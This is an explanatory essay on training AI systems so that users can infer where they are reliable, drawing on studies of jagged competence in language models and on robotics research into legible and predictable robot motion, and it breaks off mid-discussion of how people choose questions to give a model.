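# Training AI systems to be legible about where they can be trusted

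## Why users need to know where an AI system fails

An AI system has legible competence when a person who has seen a little of its work can tell which other tasks it will get right. The term "legible" comes from robotics, where researchers made robots move so that an onlooker could infer their goal early. Legibility matters for language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask the same program about contracts, rashes and broken spreadsheets and have to decide each time whether to believe the answer. The central question is whether developers can train a system so that the limits of its ability are easy to infer.

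### Training and uneven ability

A language model continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, they run it on an enormous body of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a court judgment, but it does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen material, typically requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and developers adjust the parameters to make highly rated attempts more likely. The score can reflect which answers people preferred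 or come from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known solution to a mathematics problem.

Each stage of training improves the model most on tasks that resemble its training material. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning with automatic checks had absorbed computing power meant for pretraining, and that models' abilities now "spike" near the subjects where such checks exist. The tasks that training covers well are not necessarily the ones a person would find easy.

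Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new scrambled boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few pointless moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It had assigned its opening mistakes a probability above 97%. The training boards were random scrambles, only about one in three million of which is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had seen almost no easy boards. Because a person who can solve hard boards can also solve easy ones, an observer would naturally assume the model could too.

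Much larger models fail in a similar way on ordinary requests. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a place 100 metres away, "walk" is a good answer for a coffee shop but a bad one for a car wash where they want to clean their car, since the car has to get there too. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on both kinds of request at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For coffee, the preference for walking sensibly weakened with distance. For the car wash, it weakened along a curve of the same shape, shifted somewhat towards driving. The shift was too small in six of the seven models, and at 100 metres they still favoured walking under all six phrasings of the question.

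A user could not have concluded much from a correct answer to the car wash question either. Li and colleagues also gave ten models, several of them leading commercial systems, pairs of requests that differed in one small fact, such as whether the object to be carried was a couch, which is too heavy, or a lamp, which is not. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option practically every time the hidden obstacle was there, but it also did so in 18% of trials where the obstacle was gone, compared with about 10% for human raters. A user who had tested it only on the couch would have wrongly expected it to be as reliable on the lamp.

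Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise and bury it under irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, yet models that had gone along with a bad premise could often produce the relevant fact once the researchers stripped away the surrounding task. (They kept requests that had already made a model fail, so the figure is no guide to how often this happens in daily use.)

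Researchers call the pattern jagged competence, which *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes as low average error alongside failures on particular inputs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in their 2023 report on a field experiment with management consultants, and Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a common example. A model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got about half of them right.

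### The competence boundary and two ways to misjudge it

A system's competence boundary separates the tasks it does correctly from those it does not. For Bhatia's puzzle model, the boundary lies between well-scrambled boards and nearly finished ones. In the car-wash case, it lies between two errands that look alike to anyone not thinking about where the car is.

Reliance means acting on a system's output instead of one's own judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Someone who follows a model's advice to walk to the car wash, leaving the car at home, has over-relied. An example of under-reliance is a programmer spending an hour rewriting by hand a function that the model had got right.

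People can err by accepting wrong advice from an AI or by rejecting right advice. Urging them to trust AI more, or to trust it less, reduces one error but increases the other. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), many experiments record how often people switch from their first answer to the one the AI recommended. A high switching rate is good if the advice was right and bad if it was wrong, so the rate alone doesn't show whether people relied on the AI when they should have. To reduce both errors at once, users have to tell which tasks the AI handles reliably, usually without knowing the correct answer.

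### The decision to accept or check

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) express this choice as a simple calculation. Their system is a classifier, a program that picks one label from a fixed set, such as "will repay" or "won't repay" for a loan applicant. It gives the user a recommendation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The user then either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and does the task alone, which is the only form of checking in this model. A correct final decision scores 1 and a wrong one loses β (beta). Doing the task alone lowers either score by λ (lambda), to account for the user's time and effort.

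| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | 1 | −β |
| Do the task oneself | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the probability that the recommendation is correct, and let a be the person's own accuracy. The expected payoff of accepting is

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

and the expected payoff of doing the task oneself is

a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ.

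Accepting is rational when its payoff is at least as large as the other. The −β cancels, and dividing by 1 + β leaves

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

If a person never errs (a = 1), doing the work takes away half the value of a correct answer (λ = 0.5), and a mistake loses as much as a correct answer gains (β = 1), the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. At that confidence, accepting the AI's answer is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, the same as the 1 − 0.5 from working alone. At a confidence of 0.95, accepting is worth 0.9. At 0.6 it is worth only 0.2, so the person should do the work themselves.

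The threshold falls to 0.55 if the person is right only 80% of the time, because the alternative to relying on the machine is worse. It rises to about 0.92 if the penalty for a mistake is five times the reward for a correct answer.

Bansal and colleagues assume that the user is rational, is equally accurate on every task, and can take the classifier's confidence as the true probability that it is right. The last assumption is the fragile one, as Bhatia's puzzle model shows. Bansal and colleagues observe that when a confidence score is unreliable, people use features of the situation to work out when the system fails. Tesla drivers, for example, learn to override the Autopilot depending on the road, the weather and sun glare. These drivers are estimating p for themselves, and how well they decide depends on how accurately they have located the competence boundary.

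### What average accuracy leaves out

The p in the threshold is specific to the task at hand. Published accuracy figures are averages over many tasks, and a user who has only the average must use the same p for every task. Comparing two cases under the payoffs above (a = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1) shows how much the user loses as a result. In the first case, the user cannot tell in advance which answers will be wrong, and so must accept everything or nothing. In the second, the user can tell perfectly, accepts the correct answers and does the remaining tasks by hand.

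| Average accuracy | Average payoff, failures unpredictable | Average payoff, failures fully predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 (user ignores the system) | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.50 (user ignores the system) | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A system that is right 70% of the time can be more useful than one that is right 90% of the time if the user can foresee where the first will fail but not where the second will. In practice, users can foresee some failures but not all of them.

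The same effect appears in real data, on a smaller scale. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on credit-risk records, and it was right about 73% of the time. With the same payoffs, a user who accepted every recommendation would average about 0.46, less than the 0.50 from ignoring the system. A simulated user who accepted only the recommendations above the 0.75 threshold averaged 0.575, so all of the benefit came from knowing which recommendations to accept. However, the result depends on the measure. On another measure, which gives credit according to the classifier's confidence in the true label, the team scored 0.487, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that the person would do better alone.

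The 2023 paper *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy the day is. For two more, a passenger would have to consider both conditions. The performance of the last two follows no simple pattern in either. A ranking by average performance would place all six equal, but a passenger could learn quite quickly when to take the wheel from the system that struggles with bends, and would never learn this for the last two.

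An average can also understate how often a user runs into trouble. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with answers getting worse in the gaps between them. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but 80% of the bridge's length is long spans, so the gap underfoot averages 6.8 metres for someone walking across. A walker who can tolerate no more than 6 metres should stay off this bridge, even though the 5-metre average makes it look safe. A walker who can see the pylons can use only the short spans. Gans's arithmetic assumes that tasks fall evenly along the bridge. People who mostly ask common questions, which training covers densely, would meet fewer of the gaps.

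Users will still need to know where AI systems fail as models improve. In Gans's example, doubling the number of pylons cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Recent measurements in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) fit that picture fairly well. In November 2026, they tested 18 models on elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every close variant of a task right on every repeated attempt. Kelly and colleagues built the test from tasks that at least one model had got wrong, and most of the remaining errors involved reading images, so the drop would probably be smaller on a random sample of everyday requests.

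Whether 97% is good enough depends on the stakes. If a mistake does thirty times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and the other values stay the same, the threshold rises to about 98.4%. A user who knew only that a model averages 97% would then have to redo all the work, including the 97% that was already correct.

### Three things that could change

Developers could change where the model fails, so that its errors fall on tasks where people would already distrust it. Bansal and colleagues took a step in this direction by training classifiers on the joint utility of person and machine. Developers could also change the information about the model's failures that they include in its output, to give the user a better estimate of p for the task. Or they could make answers easier to check, so that a doubtful user can do less work than the whole task would take. Only the first approach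 moves the competence boundary itself. A warning attached to the car-wash answer saves a wasted walk if the user reads it, but the user still has to work out whether to take the car.

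## Legible and predictable motion in robots

Roboticists worked on a version of this problem before chat assistants were in wide use. A person clearing a table with a robot watches its arm to see which object it is reaching for, so they can take a different one. If the arm gives no clue until it has almost arrived, the person has to wait or risk grabbing the same object. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed a mathematical model of how an onlooker guesses the robot's goal. They could use it to score any motion by how early it reveals the goal, and later planning software searched for motions with high scores. The onlooker infers a goal rather than the limits of an ability, but the method might carry over to language models. Developers would write down how people draw conclusions from behaviour (an observer model), then adjust the behaviour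 until those conclusions are right.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use making coffee to illustrate legibility and predictability. Pouring beans into a grinder is legible if someone watching infers that a cup of coffee will follow. It is predictable if someone who already knows that coffee is being made expects to see the beans go into the grinder. They also compare the two properties to handwriting. The scrawl in a person's diary is predictable because that person always writes that way, but a stranger may struggle to read it, and writing legibly for a reader takes some extra effort.

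A robot that moves as people expect does not always make its intentions clear, though earlier roboticists tended to assume it would. Its intentions are clear when only one goal could explain the motion, but not when two objects are close together, because the expected paths to them look much alike at first.

### How an observer guesses the goal

The observer model rests on a finding from psychology, the principle of rational action: people expect others, including robots, to pursue their goals efficiently. Dragan and colleagues express efficiency with a cost functional C, a rule that assigns a number to every possible trajectory ξ (xi), with lower numbers for more efficient ones. Their examples use

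C[ξ] = ½ ∫ ‖ξ′(t)‖² dt,

where ξ′(t) is the velocity at time t. If the duration is fixed and nothing is in the way, the cheapest trajectory is a straight line at constant speed. An observer who knows the goal expects that trajectory, but would not be astonished by a slightly different one. The model therefore makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(−C[ξ]), so that every extra unit of cost divides it by about 2.7. The same quantity, exp(−C[ξ]), serves as the predictability score.

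The observer infers the goal from the motion by applying Bayes' rule to this model. Suppose the hand started at S and has reached Q. The probability that it is going to G, given the motion so far, is proportional to the probability of that motion given G, multiplied by P(G), the probability the observer gave G beforehand. The probability of the motion given G is the share of the total probability of all trajectories from S to G that belongs to those beginning with that motion.

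There are infinitely many such trajectories, so Dragan and colleagues approximate each total by its largest term, the cheapest trajectory. Write V(Q, G) for the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. The result is

P(G | ξ(S→Q)) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C[ξ(S→Q)] − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)),

where ξ(S→Q) is the part of the trajectory seen so far and Z scales the probabilities of all the candidate goals to add up to 1. The numerator contains the cost already spent plus the cheapest way to finish. The denominator contains the cheapest way to have done the whole thing. A goal is plausible if the hand, having come this way, could still reach it without much waste.

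The cost of the motion so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels. With equal prior probabilities, each goal's probability is proportional to exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G)), which measures how much nearer the hand has come to that goal.

A legible trajectory keeps the probability of the real goal, R, high throughout, and above all early on. The legibility score is therefore a weighted average over time,

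Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(R | ξ(S→ξ(t))) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

with a weight such as f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration. The weight falls steadily to zero at the end, when the hand is touching the object and nobody needs to guess.

### Reaching for one of two objects

The arithmetic is easiest if cost is the length of the path. Distances are in units of 5 cm, and the hand starts at (0, 0). The real goal is an object at (3, 12), ahead and slightly to the right. The other object is at (−3, 12), so the two are 30 cm apart. Both are equally far from the start, so V(S, G) also cancels and only the remaining distances to the objects matter.

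A third of the way along, the direct path passes through (1, 4). From there, the right-hand object is 8.25 units away and the left-hand one is 8.94. The hand is only 0.70 units nearer to its goal than to the wrong object, so the observer assigns the goal a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.70), or 67%.

On a second path, the hand first swings right to (3, 4) and then goes straight ahead. At (3, 4) it is 8 units from the right-hand object and 10 from the left-hand one, and this difference of 2 raises the probability to 88%. The whole path is 13 units long, about 5% longer than the direct path of 12.4. A third path swings much further out, through (9, 4), before coming back.

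We can approximate the legibility score from the probabilities at four equally spaced moments, when the hand is 0, 4, 8 and 12 units forward, weighted 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Path | Length | Probability of real goal, 4 units forward | Probability of real goal, 8 units forward | Legibility score | Probability relative to direct path, if goal known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.4 | 67% | 91% | 0.62 | 1 |
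| Through (3, 4) | 13.0 | 88% | 96% | 0.70 | about 1/2 |
| Through (9, 4) | 19.8 | 99% | 99% | 0.74 | about 1/1,800 |

The direct path is the most predictable and the least legible of the three. Its first stretch would also be a fairly efficient start towards the wrong object. The hand can only show that it isn't heading for that object by moving in a way that would be inefficient if it were, and this makes its path to the real goal somewhat less efficient too.

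How much legibility and predictability conflict depends on the scene. If the objects are further apart, an observer can tell early from the direct path which one is the goal, so the robot has little need to exaggerate its motion. When the goal is the middle of three objects in a row, the direct path is already the most legible, since a swing to either side would suggest one of the outer two.

### Exaggeration and the trust region

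To find a legible trajectory, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), start with the most predictable one, stored as a list of points along the path. A computer calculates which way to shift each point to raise the legibility score, moves the points slightly in those directions while keeping the path smooth, and repeats. In the two-object scene, each round bends the path further from the wrong object. Such exaggeration is one of Disney's twelve principles of animation, but Dragan points out in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) that nobody had programmed it into the robot. It resulted from the mathematics, which she also applied to pointing gestures and to motion meant to deceive.

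The procedure can settle on a path that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If there is an obstacle on the side away from the wrong object, the procedure pushes the arm nearer to the obstacle than people expect. More seriously, it has no natural stopping point. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two goals and the squared-velocity cost, bending the path further always raises the score a little, even when the path is already absurd.

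The third path in the table shows why. A person who saw a hand veer 30 cm to the right of a bottle almost straight ahead might well think that the robot had broken down or was reaching for something else. The observer model can't represent either possibility, because it divides all the probability between the listed goals. The cost of the path so far counts equally against both objects, so even a bizarre detour doesn't make the model less sure that the robot is reaching for one of them.

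Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to maximise legibility only among trajectories with C[ξ] ≤ β, a limit they call a trust region. (Here β is a cap on cost, whereas in Bansal and colleagues' payoffs it was the loss from a wrong decision.) With a cap of 14 in the example above, the hand could take the path through (3, 4) but not the one through (9, 4). The cap limits the search to motions ordinary enough for the observer model to be roughly right, but it does not correct the model itself. Researchers have to find the right value of β through experiments with people.

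### Experiments with onlookers

Dragan and Srinivasa first tested whether people's judgements follow the scores. They recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them videos of a reach towards one of two nearby objects. The reacher was a dot on a plane, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was out of the frame so that gaze could not reveal the target. Each reacher made one motion with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score.

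One group of participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the predictable motion 0.8 points higher on average than the legible motion. Another group stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong guesses scored zero, and correct guesses scored more the earlier they were made. The legible motion averaged 6.75 and the predictable motion 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of motion accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

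HERB was the exception on predictability, because people found its legible reach at least as expected as its direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they thought HERB would do and why, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. A third thought it would push against the other object for support. The squared-velocity cost described none of these expectations well, and no single cost could have described them all. People disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what HERB could do, so even their inferences about its goals depended on guesses about its abilities.

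In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa varied β by making seven versions of the dot's path: the direct one (labeled β = 0) and six with caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people, showed each of them one version as a slow 28-second video, and kept 297 responses. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct path, and the average score was highest at a cap of 40.

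The researchers had expected the score to fall beyond that point, but it did not fall significantly, because the test could not detect confusion in the middle of the video. With the most exaggerated path, most viewers stopped the video to answer almost at once, the rest tended to wait until the end, and hardly anyone answered in between.

In a follow-up study, 90 people could not choose when to guess the goal. Each saw the first half of a path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher at β = 40 than at either 0 or 320. Viewers of the β = 320 path also believed much more strongly that the dot was going to neither object. (Dragan and Srinivasa print a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.02, so this looks like a misprint.) A higher score on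 the measure being optimised did not always mean that viewers understood the motion better, and the first test had not shown this.

### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 18 people prepared tea orders with a real robot rather than watching videos of one. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the matching colour. The participant could start as soon as the robot's target was clear. Each person did the whole task three times, once each with predictable, legible and "functional" motion. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but was otherwise erratic.

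The researchers took their main measurements on the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together. Participants worked out the right cup in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. In the first order, where the cups were well apart, the two motions did equally well, as the theory implies. Participants were slowest by a wide margin with functional motion, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so this result is not typical of functional motion.

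Although participants guessed earlier with legible motion than with predictable motion, their total task time was only somewhat shorter, and the difference was not significant. Video recordings showed some participants identifying the right cup early but glancing back at the robot to check before relying on their guess. Even so, 12 of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion.

Participants also said that the legible motion was what they would have expected. Some called it direct or efficient, and some called the motion that was actually direct inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising by calling a motion natural because it had been easy to work with. To check, they asked 16 new people to picture the motion they expected and then choose between two videos, without having to guess a goal. These people chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time.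 Researchers who want to know whether people can predict a machine should therefore collect predictions beforehand, because what people say afterwards may reflect how smoothly things went.

Researchers can also train the observer instead of changing the robot. In a study of familiarisation, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people examples of a robot's movements and found that they became better at predicting them. The examples helped more when the movements were natural to begin with, so practice could not make up for motion that people found strange.

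### Observers with a point of view

All these calculations assume that the observer knows exactly where the robot's hand is. A person sees it from one angle, and objects sometimes block the view. A swing to the right that is obvious from across the table may be almost invisible to someone sitting beside the robot.

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) changes the observer model to account for the person's viewpoint. It projects the trajectory and objects onto the 2D image the person sees and computes the cost there. Seen from the side, the further of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the best exaggeration is now upwards. While the hand is hidden, the observer learns nothing from its exact path, so the planner moves it in a straight line and exaggerates only the visible parts of the motion.

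In online tests with the simulated arm of a two-armed robot (278 usable responses), viewers guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the planner had allowed for their viewpoint and 20% when it had assumed an all-seeing observer. In the two-bottle scenes that Nikolaidis and colleagues illustrate, random guesses would be right half the time. If the arm test used the same arrangement, the motion planned for an all-seeing observer misled viewers, and even the better motion did worse than chance. The advantage was smaller in a simpler test with a moving dot seen from the side (196 responses). Several viewers also misunderstood the dot's motion in a new way, thinking that it had changed its mind when it came down towards the far bottle at the end.

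The legibility of a robot's motion depends on what an observer knows as well as where they sit. According to *But where are you going?*, a paper on mobile robots that share spaces with people, legibility depends on the observer's role.

A different objection is that exaggeration may be the wrong signal, or only one of several. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles standing 5 cm apart. Each person did this with and without an observer, in varying order, and had to communicate with the observer through motion alone. With the observer, people took longer (750 milliseconds on average, up from 650), opened their hand to its widest earlier in the reach, and often changed their grip, for instance by taking the bottle from the top. They hardly exaggerated their paths, except sometimes when one bottle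 partly blocked the other. Two participants in the pilot had exaggerated a great deal, but they already knew the robotics research.

Kebüde and colleagues then built these four cues into videos of a simulated robot arm and had 30 people guess its target from every combination. They measured the fraction of the video that had played when the viewer guessed correctly, counting wrong guesses as 1, so lower is better. The average was 0.53 with no cues, and exaggeration alone worsened it to 0.63. All four cues together gave the best result, 0.44, and a longer duration with a changed grip did nearly as well, at 0.46. Some of the benefit of duration may come from the measure, because the same decision time is a smaller fraction of a longer video.

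The harm from exaggeration does not refute Dragan and Srinivasa's method, because Kebüde and colleagues copied their exaggerated path from one human participant and did not optimise it. They also showed it on a flat screen from a single angle, the situation Nikolaidis and colleagues had warned about. But other results that Kebüde and colleagues review are mixed. One earlier study found that straight motions conveyed the goal better than curved ones, and another found no motion that was best for every robot. The formulas can find a good motion for a given observer model, but they do not guarantee that the model includes the cues people use.

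### Showing what a robot cannot do

In the work described so far, the robot succeeds at its task, and the person only needs to know what the task is. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) studies how a robot that fails at a task can move so that people understand both what it was supposed to do and why it cannot do it. An ordinary failure often conveys neither. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot's hand closes around it and stops, and an onlooker may conclude that the battery has died or that the robot is waiting for permission.

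The cause of a robot's failure affects what a person should expect it to do next. If the robot fails to lift a cup because the cup is too heavy, someone who thinks the battery is flat will expect it to lift the same cup after a recharge. Someone who understands the cause will expect it to fail again, though perhaps to manage a lighter cup.

Kwon and colleagues have the robot add a visible attempt after the point of failure. Let F be the position where the hand got stuck and D the position it should have reached, which for the cup is straight above F. The attempt is the trajectory that solves

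minimise c(ξ; F, D) + w Σ ‖ξ(t+1) − ξ(t)‖²

subject to the hand staying at F at every step and the arm hitting nothing.

Here ξ(t) is the configuration of the robot's joints at step t, the sum penalises jerky movement, and w sets the weight given to smoothness. The cost c is low when the attempt resembles the motion the robot would have made if it had been able to. Since the hand cannot move, the robot has to create this resemblance by moving other parts of its body.

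The researchers tried three definitions of resemblance. Copying the change in joint angles made the elbow sink when the robot was supposed to be lifting. Copying the path that each body part would have taken in a successful push made the robot swing to the left. The version that worked had the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the missing movement of the hand:

c(ξ; F, D) = Σ d(Δb, D − F), summed over the body parts b,

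where Δb is how far, and in which direction, part b moves during the attempt. For the heavy cup, D − F points upwards, so the robot raises its elbow while its hand stays on the cup. For an immovable shelf, it leans in.

The function d rewards movement that is both large and in the right direction:

d(u, v) = −‖u‖ ‖v‖ (cos θ)^k,

where θ is the angle between the two movements. In the user studies k was 3. An elbow movement 60 degrees off course then earns an eighth of the credit of one in the right direction, where k = 1 would give it half. With k = 1 the lifting arm moved a lot but twisted inwards, and a plain squared distance produced a push so slight that it barely showed.

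Two preliminary studies with 60 people each determined how the robot would present its attempt. Participants found the robot's purpose and problem clearest when it made the attempt quickly, returned at a moderate speed, and did this three times.

For the main study, Kwon and colleagues recruited 120 people and divided them among five tasks: lifting the heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, and pushing a shelf forwards or sideways. Half of each group saw the optimised attempt. The other half saw the robot back off and repeat the failing action, which was the best automatic method available. Of those who saw the optimised attempt, 95% ranked the right goal first out of four, compared with 60% of the others. The gain was largest for the pushing tasks, because a hand resting on a shelf gives less indication of the goal than a hand reaching for a cup.

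Participants also understood the cause better, though their understanding remained less certain. The correct explanation's average rank among five options improved from 3.02 to 1.98. When participants saw both versions, they rated the robot with the optimised attempts as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it again.

The method covers only failures in which the robot's hand cannot go any further. It cannot show that a robot is bad at gripping or does not recognise what it sees, and the robot has to detect that it is stuck before it can show why. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret, because the study did not measure whether people trusted the robot on the right tasks. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people who understood a failure would judge more accurately what else the robot could do, but they did not ask participants to predict whether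 it would succeed at any new task.

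## What legible competence means for a language model

Someone watching a robot reach for one of two bottles has to infer its goal from the part of the motion they have seen. Similarly, someone who has asked a chat assistant three tax questions has to infer from its answers which of their other questions it will get right. Most parts of Dragan and Srinivasa's account of the onlooker have a counterpart in the assistant case.

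| Robot motion | Language model |
|---|---|
| The robot's goal | The competence boundary |
| The motion so far | A few answers that the person knows to be right or wrong |
| How likely each goal seems before the robot moves | How likely the person thinks the model is to manage a task before seeing any answers |
| The assumption that robots move efficiently | Assumptions about which abilities go together |
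| The onlooker's inference from motion to goal | The human generalization function |
| Legible motion, which reveals the goal early | Legible competence, which reveals the boundary after a few answers |

The human generalization function describes how people, after seeing a model answer one question, revise their belief about whether it can answer another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) introduced the term in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* and estimated the function from a survey. Roboticists mostly wrote their observer models by hand until work such as *SLOT-V* (2022) likewise learned one from data.

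The assumptions about abilities transfer least well from robots to language models. An onlooker who expects a robot to move efficiently is usually about right. People judge a language model by what they know of other people. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that this misleads them, because models learn from the products of human thought, such as text, and not from the thinking itself. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practising chess endgames. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but they often filled the board with illegal positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging but would at least have checked that the app did its job.

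### Closer precedents in robotics

In two robotics studies, the observer has to infer something broader than the target of a single reach. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted passengers to anticipate what a self-driving car would do in traffic they had never seen it handle. The passenger doesn't know θ (theta), the weights the car gives to considerations such as safety and speed. A car alone on a motorway keeps to its lane at the speed limit whether it is cautious or aggressive, so the passenger learns nothing about θ. A tight merge is more informative, because a cautious car brakes and merges behind the other car, while an aggressive one speeds up and cuts in front.

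Huang and colleagues had a computer choose the scenes that would best teach θ to a simulated observer, who updates by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × … × P(example n | θ).

An exact reasoner would rule out every θ for which the car's path was not the best one, but people can't judge paths that finely. In a user study, people predicted the car's behavior significantly better after seeing examples chosen for one kind of approximate observer than after seeing examples chosen for an exact one. Examples chosen for other kinds of approximate observer gave no such advantage. People also did best when the examples covered every strategy the car might use. They needed to see the car brake as well as cut in.

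*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes people working with a robot whose abilities they don't know. A person and a robot repeatedly clear a table together. The robot has no information about where one of the bins is and may knock another bin off the table. It also cannot lift the furthest bottle, which is full of water. A person who sees a bin fall will probably move the bins next time, but still won't know that the robot can't lift the bottle. The robot can show them this by trying to lift it and failing.

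Whether a deliberate failure is worthwhile depends on how long the collaboration will last. Suppose the team earns R₂ per round from a plan the person already understands, and could earn a higher R₁ from a plan that requires them to know the robot's limits. When the robot tries the better plan, the person understands it in time with probability α. Otherwise the round earns only C₁, and the robot returns to the familiar plan. With n rounds left, counting this one, trying it is worthwhile if

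α n (R₁ − R₂) > (1 − α)(R₂ − C₁).

If R₁ is 10, R₂ is 8, C₁ is 0 and α is one half, the attempt is worthwhile with five or more rounds left. The failure lowers the team's reward once, but the team benefits in every later round. In an experiment, robots that planned this way performed significantly better with human partners than robots that expected their partners to adopt the robot's whole plan at once.

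### Where the analogy breaks

A robot's planner takes the goal as given and chooses among many motions that reach it, so it can bend the path to make the goal clearer and the robot will still pick up the right bottle. A language model's developer can't adjust answers in the same way, because the competence boundary is just which answers are right, and changing the answers changes the boundary. No one knows in advance where that boundary is, either. Unlike the planner, which has the bottle's coordinates, the developer has only scores on a sample of tasks and has to estimate the same boundary that users are supposed to infer.

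Roboticists usually distinguish a robot's ability from its legibility. A robot can make its goal obvious and still fail at the task, for example by dropping a bottle. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) ties competency to the robot's past behaviour and legibility to its current motion.

The space of tasks is also open-ended. Dragan and Srinivasa's onlooker divides probability among a few listed goals and learns which one was right when the hand reaches it. Nobody can list all the tasks people might bring to a chat assistant, and even 20 tasks, each of which a model gets either right or wrong, allow more than a million possible boundaries (2²⁰). Unlike the onlooker, who learns the goal, a user never sees the whole boundary. It is therefore more practical to measure what people believe about one new task at a time than to ask which complete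 boundary they have in mind.

Finally, users choose which tasks to give a model based on what they believe it can do, so their beliefs affect how often it fails them. By contrast, an onlooker's guess about which bottle a robot will take has no effect on which one it takes.

### Performance on the questions people choose

Vafa and colleagues built their framework around this last difference. For a model f and a question x, let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark score is

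Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)),

where p(x) is the share of the test that each question makes up, which the testers fix in advance. Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of each question among those that people choose to give this particular model:

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x)).

A model can raise this score by getting more answers right and lower it by leading people to ask the wrong questions.

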